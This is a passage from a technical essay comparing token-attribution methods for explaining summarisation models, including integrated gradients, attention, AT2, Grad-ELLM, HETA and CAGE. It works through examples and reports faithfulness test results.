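Completeness assumes that $f$ changes smoothly along the path. This assumption fails in mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As the input moves away from the baseline, a router may suddenly switch experts and make the output jump.

Gradients cannot detect a jump. In an extreme case, $f$ might be 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Its gradient would be 0 on both sides, so the attributions would add up to 0 however many steps were used, although $f$ had risen by 1.

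Nguyen measured the residual on OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier experiment, using 60 questions. The residual is a percentage of the change in the target's logit:

| Steps | Median residual, router chooses again at each step | Median residual, experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | not stated |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With ordinary routing, more steps did not steadily reduce the error. In the frozen version, every point on the path used the experts the model had chosen for the real input. This reduced the error for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Nguyen also ran the code on a linear model, where its results were almost exact, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral showed a similar pattern.

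Freezing the experts slightly changes what the scores measure, because they then exclude any effect a source token has on which expert the router selects.

The rankings were more useful than these residuals suggest. Nguyen compared the effect of removing the top-ranked tokens with that of removing tokens in random order. Integrated gradients did better than random order for 91% of the target tokens. In the reverse test, which added tokens back, it did better for 78%. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

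Random order is an easy baseline to beat, but the result shows that a ranking can be informative even when its scores don't add up. A small residual doesn't guarantee that the scores are informative. Nguyen cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on some tasks, such as finding spurious features. The residual is still worth reporting because it affects claims about amounts. For example, saying that a line "accounts for 40%" of a prediction is unjustified when half of the change is missing from the scores.

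### What an attention weight measures

An attention head gives each token it can read a weight and then takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors:

$$a_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is a query vector for the position where the model is writing, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1. In BART's cross-attention, these tokens are the source tokens. *Attend to the Right Context* (2022), which uses cross-attention to control what a summary covers, makes the common assumption that source tokens with higher weights have more influence on the next word.

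The formula shows one reason this may be wrong. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as much. Later layers may then amplify either contribution or make no use of it.

After several layers, each vector also combines information from many tokens. The vector at "minister" contains information from "prime" and from the rest of the article, so a large attention weight on that position does not show that the word "minister" itself mattered.

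Some tokens also receive large weights without carrying any content. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when the head uses nothing from the text, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the start-of-text token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Xu and Durrett ignored special tokens when they computed attention scores. This is sensible for ranking source words, but it can hide how little weight a head put on the source. If 95% of the weight is on the start token, rescaling the other 5% to add up to 1 makes the head look as if it depended entirely on the source.

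A large model has many heads in many layers, so an attention-based method must combine their weights. Xu and Durrett pooled the heads in BART's last layer. *OmniTrace* (2026) averages the heads in the later layers of decoder-only models and adds up the weights on each source sentence. Attention rollout, a 2020 method described by Bau Lab, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input tokens. This accounts for some of the mixing between positions but treats the whole network as if it only took averages.

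### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation. According to Bau Lab's summary of their tests, attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. It is hard to see why either set of weights should count as the explanation if both lead to the same answer.

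The second finding does not show that the original attention weights were wrong. In the diabetes example, the model could move its attention from one line to the other and still write "diabetes", even if the original weights correctly indicated which line it had read. Xu and Durrett accept that others have questioned attention, but cite later work by Wiegreffe and Pinter and by Serrano and Smith for the view that it still has some value.

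More recent results suggest that the answer depends on the task. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one test they deleted the highest-ranked tokens, 5% of the input at a time, and measured how readily the model's answer flipped. Higher figures are better:

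| Task | Model | Last-layer attention | Input times gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Llama | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Judging film reviews | Mistral | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.189 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | Llama | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | Mistral | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

Attention was clearly better than input times gradient for film reviews, where a few emotional words often determine the answer. Input times gradient was better when the model had to find a fact in a passage, and attention on Llama barely beat random scores. Summarising a document is probably closer to the passage task, though neither task involves writing a summary.

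Attention may be more useful when a method learns which heads are reliable. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give the example of Phi-3.5-mini answering a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the distances in the answer. Two other heads concentrated on text that seemed unrelated, so averaging all the heads would obscure the useful one's weights.

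Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source part $i$, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, they remove random parts of the input in a set of training examples and fit the scores to the effects. After that, explaining a new response requires no removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that remove text afresh for every example, and was several times more efficient. It can also trace an answer to the "thoughts" that a reasoning model writes first.

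In AT2, attention weights become reliable only after they are checked against the effects of removing parts of the source, so AT2 does not show that attention weights alone explain a model. Anyone using AT2 on medical records would need to test whether coefficients learned from other texts still work.

### Attention and relevance in earlier summarisers

Direct studies of summarisers are older and mostly concern models no longer in use. *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (2024) reports that Baan and colleagues found in 2019 that they could remove attention heads from a summariser without significantly reducing its performance. A large weight in such a head cannot be good evidence of what the summary depended on, although other heads may have compensated for its removal.

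*Analysis of GraphSum's Attention Weights to Improve the Explainability of Multi-Document Summarization* (2021) examined whether attention could show which paragraphs a summary came from. It added up the attention weights on each paragraph over all the tokens of a summary sentence, then correlated these totals with the paragraph's textual similarity to the summary. Similar wording suggests that a paragraph supports a sentence, but even a perfect correlation would not show which paragraph caused the model to write it.

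Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, tried another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the target word's logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each neuron among the neurons that fed into it. Leaving out small correction terms, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} z_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

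where $z_i$ is the output of the earlier neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to the later neuron $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has to pass on. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, they would get 6 and 2.

Tuckey and colleagues applied this to a recurrent network trained on CNN/DailyMail. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one word at a time. They computed a separate map of the source for each of the first 50 words of a summary. The 50 maps were almost identical, even for unrelated words such as "the" and "investigation". The maps were also unrelated to the attention weights, which changed a lot from word to word. One summary was largely about a video, but the maps did not highlight "video" in the article.

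They then averaged the maps and deleted the 7% of words with the highest relevance. For some articles the summary broke down, while deleting the 7% with the lowest relevance did much less damage. For others there was no clear difference. A reader could not have told by looking at the maps which ones had passed this test.

Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the decoder got most of its information from the encoder's overall representation and made little use of attention. The near-identical maps could also come from the method. Where the network multiplies a signal by a gate, which controls how much of it passes, their rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. A source word would therefore get no relevance for opening a gate, even if that affected the summary. The network also summarised poorly and often repeated itself, so these results are weak evidence against relevance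 propagation in current models.

A more general objection, noted in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), is that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, can do the same. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

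### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan designed for decoder-only models, combines gradients with attention. In each chosen layer, token $i$ receives

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_c}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the target's logit, $o_c$ is component $c$ of the attention output, and $v_{ic}$ is the same component of the token's value vector. The gradient $w_c$ shows whether increasing that component would raise the logit. A token scores highly if the model attended to it and what it contributed pushed the logit up. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the method does not show which tokens made the target less likely.

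Huang and Chan compute the weight $\lambda_i$ by rescaling the similarities between query and keys to run from 0 to 1, rather than using the model's actual attention weight. This gives more credit to tokens that resemble the most attended one, which they argue probably contain similar information. The rescaling might help a reader find a second mention of diabetes, but it can also credit a token that the model hardly used. The actual attention weights did better in the deletion test on Llama, averaging 0.284 against 0.269 for the rescaled weights.

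Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on film reviews, yes/no questions, questions about stories and biographies, but not on summaries. Its main success was on their corrected version of Soft-NC, a measure that randomly blanks out high-scoring tokens and records how far the prediction moves. On Llama, its average lead came entirely from the yes/no questions:

| Average corrected Soft-NC on Llama | Grad-ELLM | DeepLIFT | Attention | Value zeroing |
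|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Without the yes/no questions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Value zeroing sets each token's value vector to zero inside the network and measures the effect. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the corrected version of Soft-NS, which keeps high-scoring tokens instead of removing them, Grad-ELLM came seventh out of nine methods, including random scoring, on both models. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that did best on these measures for each dataset and model. This probably gave Grad-ELLM an advantage, since they left most of the other methods at their default settings.

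Its clearest strength is speed. These are the average times to explain the result for one film review:

| Method | Seconds on Llama | Seconds on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Their score for the influence of token $i$ on the target is

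$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the target, using attention rollout and the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. None of the three parts can be negative, so HETA cannot show whether a token made the target more or less likely.

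They argue that gradients and integrated gradients can both miss important inputs where $f$ is flat. In their example, $f$ is 0 everywhere from the baseline to the real input, so integrated gradients gives every input a score of 0. They count this as a failure because a larger input would have raised $f$. But integrated gradients divides up the difference in $f$ between the baseline and the input, which is 0 here. The second derivatives are also 0 in a flat region, so using curvature would not help.

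HETA does no better with the two diabetes lines. When both are present, $f$ is flat, so $S_i$ is 0. Masking one line leaves the prediction unchanged, so $I_i$ is also 0. HETA therefore scores both lines 0, while integrated gradients gives each 0.5.

Second derivatives could in principle reveal words that matter only in combination. For 500 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 components, the full Hessian has about four trillion entries, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate the curvature from random samples. Their formula uses only the entries that relate a token's embedding to itself, and leaves out those that connect two different tokens, where such combinations would appear.

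HETA's reported advantage depends heavily on the measure. These results are for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on LongRA, a dataset that tests whether models can connect related words across distracting sentences. ReAGent, one of the methods compared, replaces tokens with alternatives that another language model proposes.

| Measure (higher is better) | HETA | ReAGent | ContextCite | Integrated gradients |
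|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | 10.3 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 1.87 |
| Soft-NS | 2.31 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary deletion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary insertion | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

HETA's Soft-NC score is more than five times that of integrated gradients, but on ordinary deletion it leads by only 0.08. GiLOT, the strongest competitor on the ordinary tests, scored 0.59 and 0.49. Pramanik and colleagues report that results varied by up to 0.04 between runs, so that lead could be due to chance. Huang and Chan found a serious problem with the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which can reward a method for giving high scores to many tokens. In their film review test, random scores beat integrated gradients on Soft-NS, 0.132 to 0.089.

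HETA also did well on 2,000 texts that Pramanik and colleagues made by joining an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They define the score as the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. The shares add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 1, yet they report scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. These figures must be on a different scale, and it is unclear what they mean.

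HETA's reported running time is also puzzling, because it is short for a method that reruns the model with each token masked. Explaining 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens with GPT-J took 455 seconds, or less than half a second per example, and used 53 gigabytes of memory. By comparison, value zeroing took Huang and Chan over 45 seconds per review. An approximate version of HETA, which splits the text into overlapping windows and simplifies the Hessian, took 245 seconds and used 32 gigabytes, with slightly lower scores.

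For a summariser with open weights, input times gradient is still a reasonable method to try before these newer ones. It is fast, keeps the sign of each token's influence, and came close to the best method in Xu and Durrett's tests on actual summaries. Integrated gradients took about ten times as long on Llama, but the extra time is easier to justify for medical records, where the same fact often appears in several notes.

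## Words that draw on several sentences or on earlier summary words

A summary word sometimes depends on two parts of the source together. A ranked list of source tokens can mislead in these cases because it presents each token's contribution as separate, as if a reader could check them one at a time. Suppose a hospital record contains the lines "Creatinine 95 on admission" and "Creatinine 210 on day 3", where creatinine is a blood test of kidney function. The summary says that creatinine has "risen", which neither line shows by itself.

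### How two source lines can combine

Let $f(1,0)$ be the word's probability when the model sees only the first line, $f(1,1)$ its probability with both, and so on. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not explain:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The table shows three invented cases. In each, the word has a probability of 0 with neither line and 0.9 with both.

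| How the lines combine | Probability with one line | Gain from adding a line to an empty source | Loss from removing a line from the full source | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each line has a Shapley value of 0.45 in all three cases, so Shapley values cannot distinguish the cases. The word "risen" belongs in the last row, because neither line produces the prediction alone and removing either one eliminates it. Testing each line alone and then removing each in turn takes about two model runs per line and shows which case applies.

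Methods that work inside the network face the same problem whenever two changing quantities are multiplied together. In attention, for example, the model multiplies a weight by a value. Suppose that restoring the masked source raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3, so the product rises by 1.6. The change in the weight alone accounts for 0.4 of this, and so does the change in the value alone. The remaining 0.8 arises only because both changed. DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, splits this remainder equally between the two. This is a reasonable convention and helps the final token scores add up to the measured change, but those scores no longer show how much of the effect was joint.

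### Searching for fused words

Xu and Durrett look for sentence fusion among the summary words whose probability stays below 0.5 whichever single sentence of the article the summariser is shown. For each of these words, they show the summariser every possible pair of sentences. They count the word as a case of fusion if some pair raises its probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence.

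They found such a pair in 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum. They do not define "cases" precisely, but the percentages are probably shares of the words that no single sentence could produce. If they were shares of all words, CNN/DailyMail would have nearly three times as much fusion as XSum, which is unlikely because CNN/DailyMail summaries copy much more from the source.

Most of the cases examined reflected content selection at the beginning of the summary rather than fusion in the usual sense. At that point the model has written little or nothing and could open in many ways, and a second sentence may simply make one topic stand out. The other cases were closer to classic fusion or involved coreference, such as working out that "she" and "Dujardin" refer to the same person.

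The search misses words that need three sentences, and words whose probability a pair raises only from, say, 0.45 to 0.9. The computation also grows quickly with the length of the source. An article of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, but a medical record of 300 lines has 44,850.

### The mountain-bike race and the retiring horse

In Xu and Durrett's first example, the summary begins "Britain's Laura Atherton has won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup". The model has to predict "UCI", the name of the international cycling federation, without seeing it in the article. Given only a sentence that calls Atherton the world champion and mentions the 2016 World Cup title, the model assigns "UCI" a probability of 0.09. Given only a sentence reporting that "Trek Factory Racing's Atherton" won the final race ahead of riders from Australia and France, it assigns 0.16. Given both sentences, it assigns 0.71.

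The interaction is therefore at least 0.71 − 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.46, even if the word's probability was zero without the article. Xu and Durrett suggest that phrases such as "world champion" and "France" may have indicated an international event. One sentence may instead have supplied the competition, while the other supplied the sport by naming a cycling team. Replacing the team's name and then "France" in the pair of sentences would help to decide between these explanations.

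The summary also wrongly gives the rider's first name as "Laura", when Rachel Atherton won that title. Analysing "UCI" cannot reveal this error, because "Laura" is already in the prefix when the model predicts "UCI".

The second example concerns Charlotte Dujardin, a British dressage rider, and her horse Valegro. These are the probabilities for the word under study:

| What the model sees | Probability |
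|---|---|
| Sentence 1: Dujardin and Valegro won gold at London 2012 | 0.01 |
| Sentence 2: she says the Olympics in Brazil will be the horse's last | 0.00 |
| Sentence 3: Dujardin speaks of "Valegro's retirement after Rio" | 0.01 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 together | 0.63 |

Ranking the sentences individually would put sentence 2 last of the three, although it is in the best pair. Xu and Durrett's sentence-first shortcut for occlusion could discard sentence 2 for the same reason.

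The summary says that Dujardin will retire after the Rio Olympics. The pair of sentences suggests that the model took the retirement from the article but attached it to the wrong subject. Xu and Durrett conclude that the model ignored the horse.

But this does not explain why the model made the error, because a correct summary could draw on the same two sentences. The model may have learned from sports news that athletes retire more often than horses, or "Dujardin says" in the prefix may have made "she" the likely next word. A contrastive test could measure how the gap between "she" and "her", as in "her horse", changes when "the horse's" is removed from sentence 2.

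Such errors may be common in fused sentences. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge fused sentences from five summarisers. Most were grammatical, but they were often unfaithful to the article. Readers therefore cannot rely on awkward wording to spot a bad combination.

### Recording the combination in advance

A system can also choose the source sentences before it writes, instead of searching for the right pair afterwards. In *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a small program for each output sentence. The program lists source sentences and the operations to apply to them, such as paraphrasing, compressing or fusing. Separate calls to a model then carry out these operations, and every source sentence used becomes a citation.

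They tested this with GPT-4o on summaries that each covered several news articles. The baseline was asking the model to write and cite at the same time. Compared with that baseline, an automatic measure of how well the cited sentences supported the summary rose from 55.2 to 90.0, and the share of summary sentences without a citation fell from 32.4% to zero. Overlap with the reference summaries changed little, as ROUGE-L fell from 20.0 to 19.3.

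This record shows which sentences the fusion step received, but not how it used them. A model given both dressage sentences could still wrongly write that the rider had retired. The program may also contain information from other sentences, because the model that writes its instructions receives all the documents.

Wan and colleagues can also construct a program for a text that already exists. On long answers to questions, this method was much better than asking a language model directly at identifying the source sentences that people had marked. The program shows one way to produce the text, which may not be how the original author or model produced it.

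### Influence through earlier summary words

A source sentence can also affect a summary word by first affecting an earlier summary word. Scores that cover only the source text miss this indirect effect. For example, if the record's diagnosis line leads a model to write "atrial fibrillation", that phrase then makes "warfarin" more likely.

Walker and Ewetz trace such routes with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which they introduced in December 2025. CAGE starts from an existing attribution method and scores the influence of all earlier tokens, in both the prompt and the generated text, on each new token. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total:

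$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\max(s_{t,j},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{t,k},0)}$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the original score of token $j$ for generated token $t$. The results form a graph whose links run from earlier tokens to later ones, and the links into each generated token add up to 1. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path, and adding up all the paths gives the total:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

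$A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths through one intermediate token, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because no path can go back to an earlier token.

For example, take three words from a summary, "fibrillation", "warfarin" and "5", and two lines from the record, one with the diagnosis and one with the medication and dose. The direct shares might be:

| Summary word | Diagnosis line | Medication line | "fibrillation" | "warfarin" |
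|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fibrillation" | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| "warfarin" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| "5" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The diagnosis line's total share of "warfarin" is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$, and the medication line's is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. The medication line has more direct influence, but the diagnosis line has more total influence once the indirect path is included.

The diagnosis line has no direct influence on "5", but three paths connect them:

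- through "fibrillation": $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$;
- through "warfarin": $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$;
- through "fibrillation" and then "warfarin": $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$.

These add up to 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for the medication line. This is a sensible explanation of why the model wrote about a warfarin dose at all. But it could mislead a clinician checking the dose, because the diagnosis line gets 41% of the credit for a number it does not contain. CAGE passes on all the sources of "warfarin", regardless of which ones mattered for predicting "5".

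Because every path leads back to the prompt, the normalisation also makes the prompt's shares add up to 1 for every word, even one such as "Khan" that BART could predict without the article. CAGE therefore cannot replace the earlier test of whether a word depends on the source. Setting negative scores to zero hides evidence against a word, such as a line reporting that the dose was reduced.

### How CAGE performed

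Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They combined it with five attribution methods and compared each combination with the usual approach, which adds up only the prompt's direct scores. The models had to list three of nine facts, solve mathematical word problems, and answer questions that required several steps. None of the tasks involved summarising a document, although listing facts is fairly close to summarising by copying sentences.

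They then deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the task and models. Some differences were tiny, and with one method on the fact-listing task, the test result went only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better). The gain was larger for Qwen 3 8B with simple sentence removal on the multi-step questions, from 0.305 to 0.230.

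A second test used the word problems, to which Walker and Ewetz had added irrelevant sentences. It measured how many of the original sentences received close to an equal share of the attribution. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. Methods that spread credit evenly do better on this test, and adding up many paths tends to spread credit evenly, so I would give the deletion results more weight.

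In the fact-listing task, CAGE also gave credit to facts the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz see this as a strength, because the model has to keep track of those facts to avoid repeating them. But it could distract someone checking a summary, since a line the model has already covered might be highlighted for a later, unrelated sentence.

### Long reasoning before the summary

Indirect influence matters more when a model reasons at length before it answers. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3 8B find facts scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the input received 19% of the attribution for the answer, and 26% of the key input tokens ranked in the top tenth. With reasoning, these figures fell to 7% and 9%, although the model answered correctly both times. Concluding from the low input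 share that the source did not matter would be another case of the self-attribution fallacy.

FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, first scores how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. It then traces the reasoning tokens back to the tokens that led to them, using the reasoning tokens' scores as weights. Even one such extra step made the attributions more faithful. FlashTrace handles a whole span in a single pass, which made it over 130 times as fast as existing methods. Pan and colleagues criticise CAGE for requiring a lot of computation and for working only with whole sentences.

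Following only a few strong paths may miss important evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images, where the key evidence is an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths, because its influence had passed through many weak paths in the model's reasoning. A diagnosis that recurs throughout a model's reasoning might affect a clinical summary in a similar way, but Yuan and colleagues tested only visual questions.

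### From token scores to phrases and sentences

Readers usually want to see a phrase or a sentence, so someone has to combine the token scores. The rule they choose can decide which sentence comes first, as three invented sentences show:

| Source sentence | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 tokens | 0.04 each | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B, 10 tokens | One of 0.50, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | **0.50** |
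| C, 2 tokens | 0.15 each | 0.30 | **0.15** | 0.15 |

The sum favours long sentences, because many small scores add up, while the mean favours short ones. The maximum captures a single decisive token, such as a dose, but discards the other scores in the sentence. It also slightly favours long sentences, which are more likely to contain a high score by chance.

When the target is a phrase, voting can select its source sentence. Each token in the phrase gives one vote to the sentence containing its highest-scoring source token, and the sentence with the most votes is selected. Votes count equally whether the highest score leads by a little or a lot, so in "discharged on warfarin 5 mg", "on" counts as much as "5".

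*OmniTrace* found that the rank correlation between a quoted passage's score and its number of tokens was +0.51 with sums and −0.60 with means. Neither figure proves a bias by itself, because a longer passage often contains more information and may really have more influence. But switching between sums and means can reverse a ranking.

Summing token scores is better justified when the scores add up to a measured change, as they do in DeltaTrace, because a sentence's sum is then its share of that change. However, positive and negative scores can cancel. A sentence with scores of 0.6 and −0.5 has a sum of only 0.1, though it contains strong evidence both for and against the word, so showing the positive and negative totals separately is useful.

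For their removal-based methods, Walker and Ewetz remove whole sentences, which avoids having to choose a rule for combining token scores. For their other methods, they average the token scores. With fused words, the sentences should also be removed as a group, because their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. Removing either creatinine line lowers the probability of "risen" by 0.9, and so does removing both. An interface would show this better by highlighting the two lines as a pair than by giving each its own percentage.

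## Checking whether the highlighted tokens drove the word

A list of high-scoring tokens can look sensible even if the model did not use them. One check is to give the model only the tokens at the top of the list, or the whole source without them, and see how well it still predicts the word. The result should be compared with the same test on randomly chosen tokens, because almost any damage to a source makes a summariser's predictions worse.

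### Showing and removing

Xu and Durrett run four tests on the source-dependent words of XSum summaries:

- show the model only the highest-ranked tokens;
- show it the whole article with those tokens masked;
- show it only the highest-ranked sentences;
- show it the article without those sentences.

Each test keeps the prefix and measures the negative log-likelihood of the word that the full summariser wrote. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and 0.01 gives 4.61. With a good ranking, this value falls quickly when the model receives only the top-ranked text and rises quickly when that text is missing. Many papers call the first test "sufficiency" and the second "comprehensiveness".

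BART's tokens are often fragments of words, which complicates both token tests. Masking only "Bur" in "Burberry" would leave "berry" visible, which would reveal the word. Xu and Durrett therefore show or mask the neighbouring tokens too, and count them towards the total.

### Sufficient and necessary tokens

Showing and removing can give opposite answers about the same token. Xu and Durrett illustrate this with the sentence about David Cameron and Sadiq Khan, using the token that occlusion ranked highest for each word:

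| Word | Top-ranked token | Probability when the model sees only that token (nothing → token) | Probability when that token is masked (full article → masked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" | "minister" | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| "Sadiq" (first piece) | "Khan" | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| "mayoral" | "100" | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

The first row is the earlier example of a token that is nearly sufficient but not necessary. "Khan" is necessary for "Sadiq" but not sufficient. Removing it makes the model much less likely to write the name, but "Khan" alone is not enough, presumably because the model also needs context showing that the article is about London politics. The token "100" is neither sufficient nor necessary for "mayoral", although it ranked first.

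The difference between necessary and sufficient matters to someone who wants to correct a summary. If a line with the wrong dose in a medical record is necessary for the wrong dose in the summary, correcting that line should remove the error from the summary. If the line is only sufficient, another line may produce the same error after the correction.

### Which methods passed

The next table gives the average negative log-likelihood for the token tests. It was 4.61 with none of the article as input and 0.92 with all of it. These values correspond to probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.40.

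| Method | 1 token shown (lower is better) | 16 shown | 1 token masked (higher is better) | 16 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.52 | 2.08 | 1.56 | 3.46 |
| Input times gradient | 3.74 | 2.19 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| Attention | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Occlusion | 4.28 | 2.23 | 1.30 | 2.98 |
| First tokens of the article | 4.44 | 3.01 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Random tokens | 4.43 | 3.52 | 1.06 | 2.89 |

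Integrated gradients did best in every column. The 16 tokens it selected raised the word's probability from about 0.01 to 0.12, while 16 random tokens raised it only to 0.03.

By design, no other method should beat occlusion on the test with one masked token, but occlusion scored 1.30, well below the 1.56 of integrated gradients. Perhaps the masking differed in some way between occlusion's scoring and the test.

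The sentence tests were much closer:

| Test | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence shown | **1.68** | 1.97 | 2.99 |
| 2 shown | **1.33** | 1.42 | 2.47 |
| 3 shown | 1.22 | **1.20** | 2.16 |
| 4 shown | 1.17 | **1.09** | 1.93 |
| 1 sentence removed | 1.74 | **1.86** | 1.04 |
| 2 removed | 2.13 | **2.17** | 1.20 |
| 3 removed | **2.40** | 2.34 | 1.35 |
| 4 removed | **2.60** | 2.44 | 1.49 |

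Xu and Durrett conclude that integrated gradients performs best across all their tests. It does have the best averages, but its average lead over occlusion for sentence removal is only 0.02. Occlusion scores better in four of the eight individual comparisons. The two methods perform about equally well for highlighting whole sentences, but the gradient methods are clearly better for single words.

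### Cut-up text is unfamiliar to the model

An article with holes in it raises the same doubt as an empty source: the prediction may change only because the input is strange.

The two baselines in the token tests suggest that this is a real problem. Showing the first 16 tokens of an article gives a figure of 3.01, compared with 3.52 for 16 random tokens, so the first 16 are more useful. Masking them should therefore do more damage, but it raises the figure only from 0.92 to 1.21, while masking 16 random tokens raises it to 2.89. Much of the harm from masking probably comes from scattering masks through the article, not from the information they hide. Masking 16 random tokens raises the figure by over three quarters as much as masking the 16 that integrated gradients selects.

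Xu and Durrett answer the objection in two ways. They use masks, which BART was pretrained on, and they repeat the tests with whole sentences, which keeps the text grammatical. The second answer is stronger because the sentence test separates a good ranking from a poor one much better. Removing four random sentences produces only about a third of the rise produced by removing four chosen by integrated gradients.

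Masks are a worse choice for many current models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange altered film reviews looked to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model found it harder to predict than 99% of the original sentences. These are the ranges across three attribution methods, which chose the tokens to alter:

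| What happened to the chosen tokens | Unfamiliar to the off-the-shelf model | Unfamiliar to the model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a mask | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
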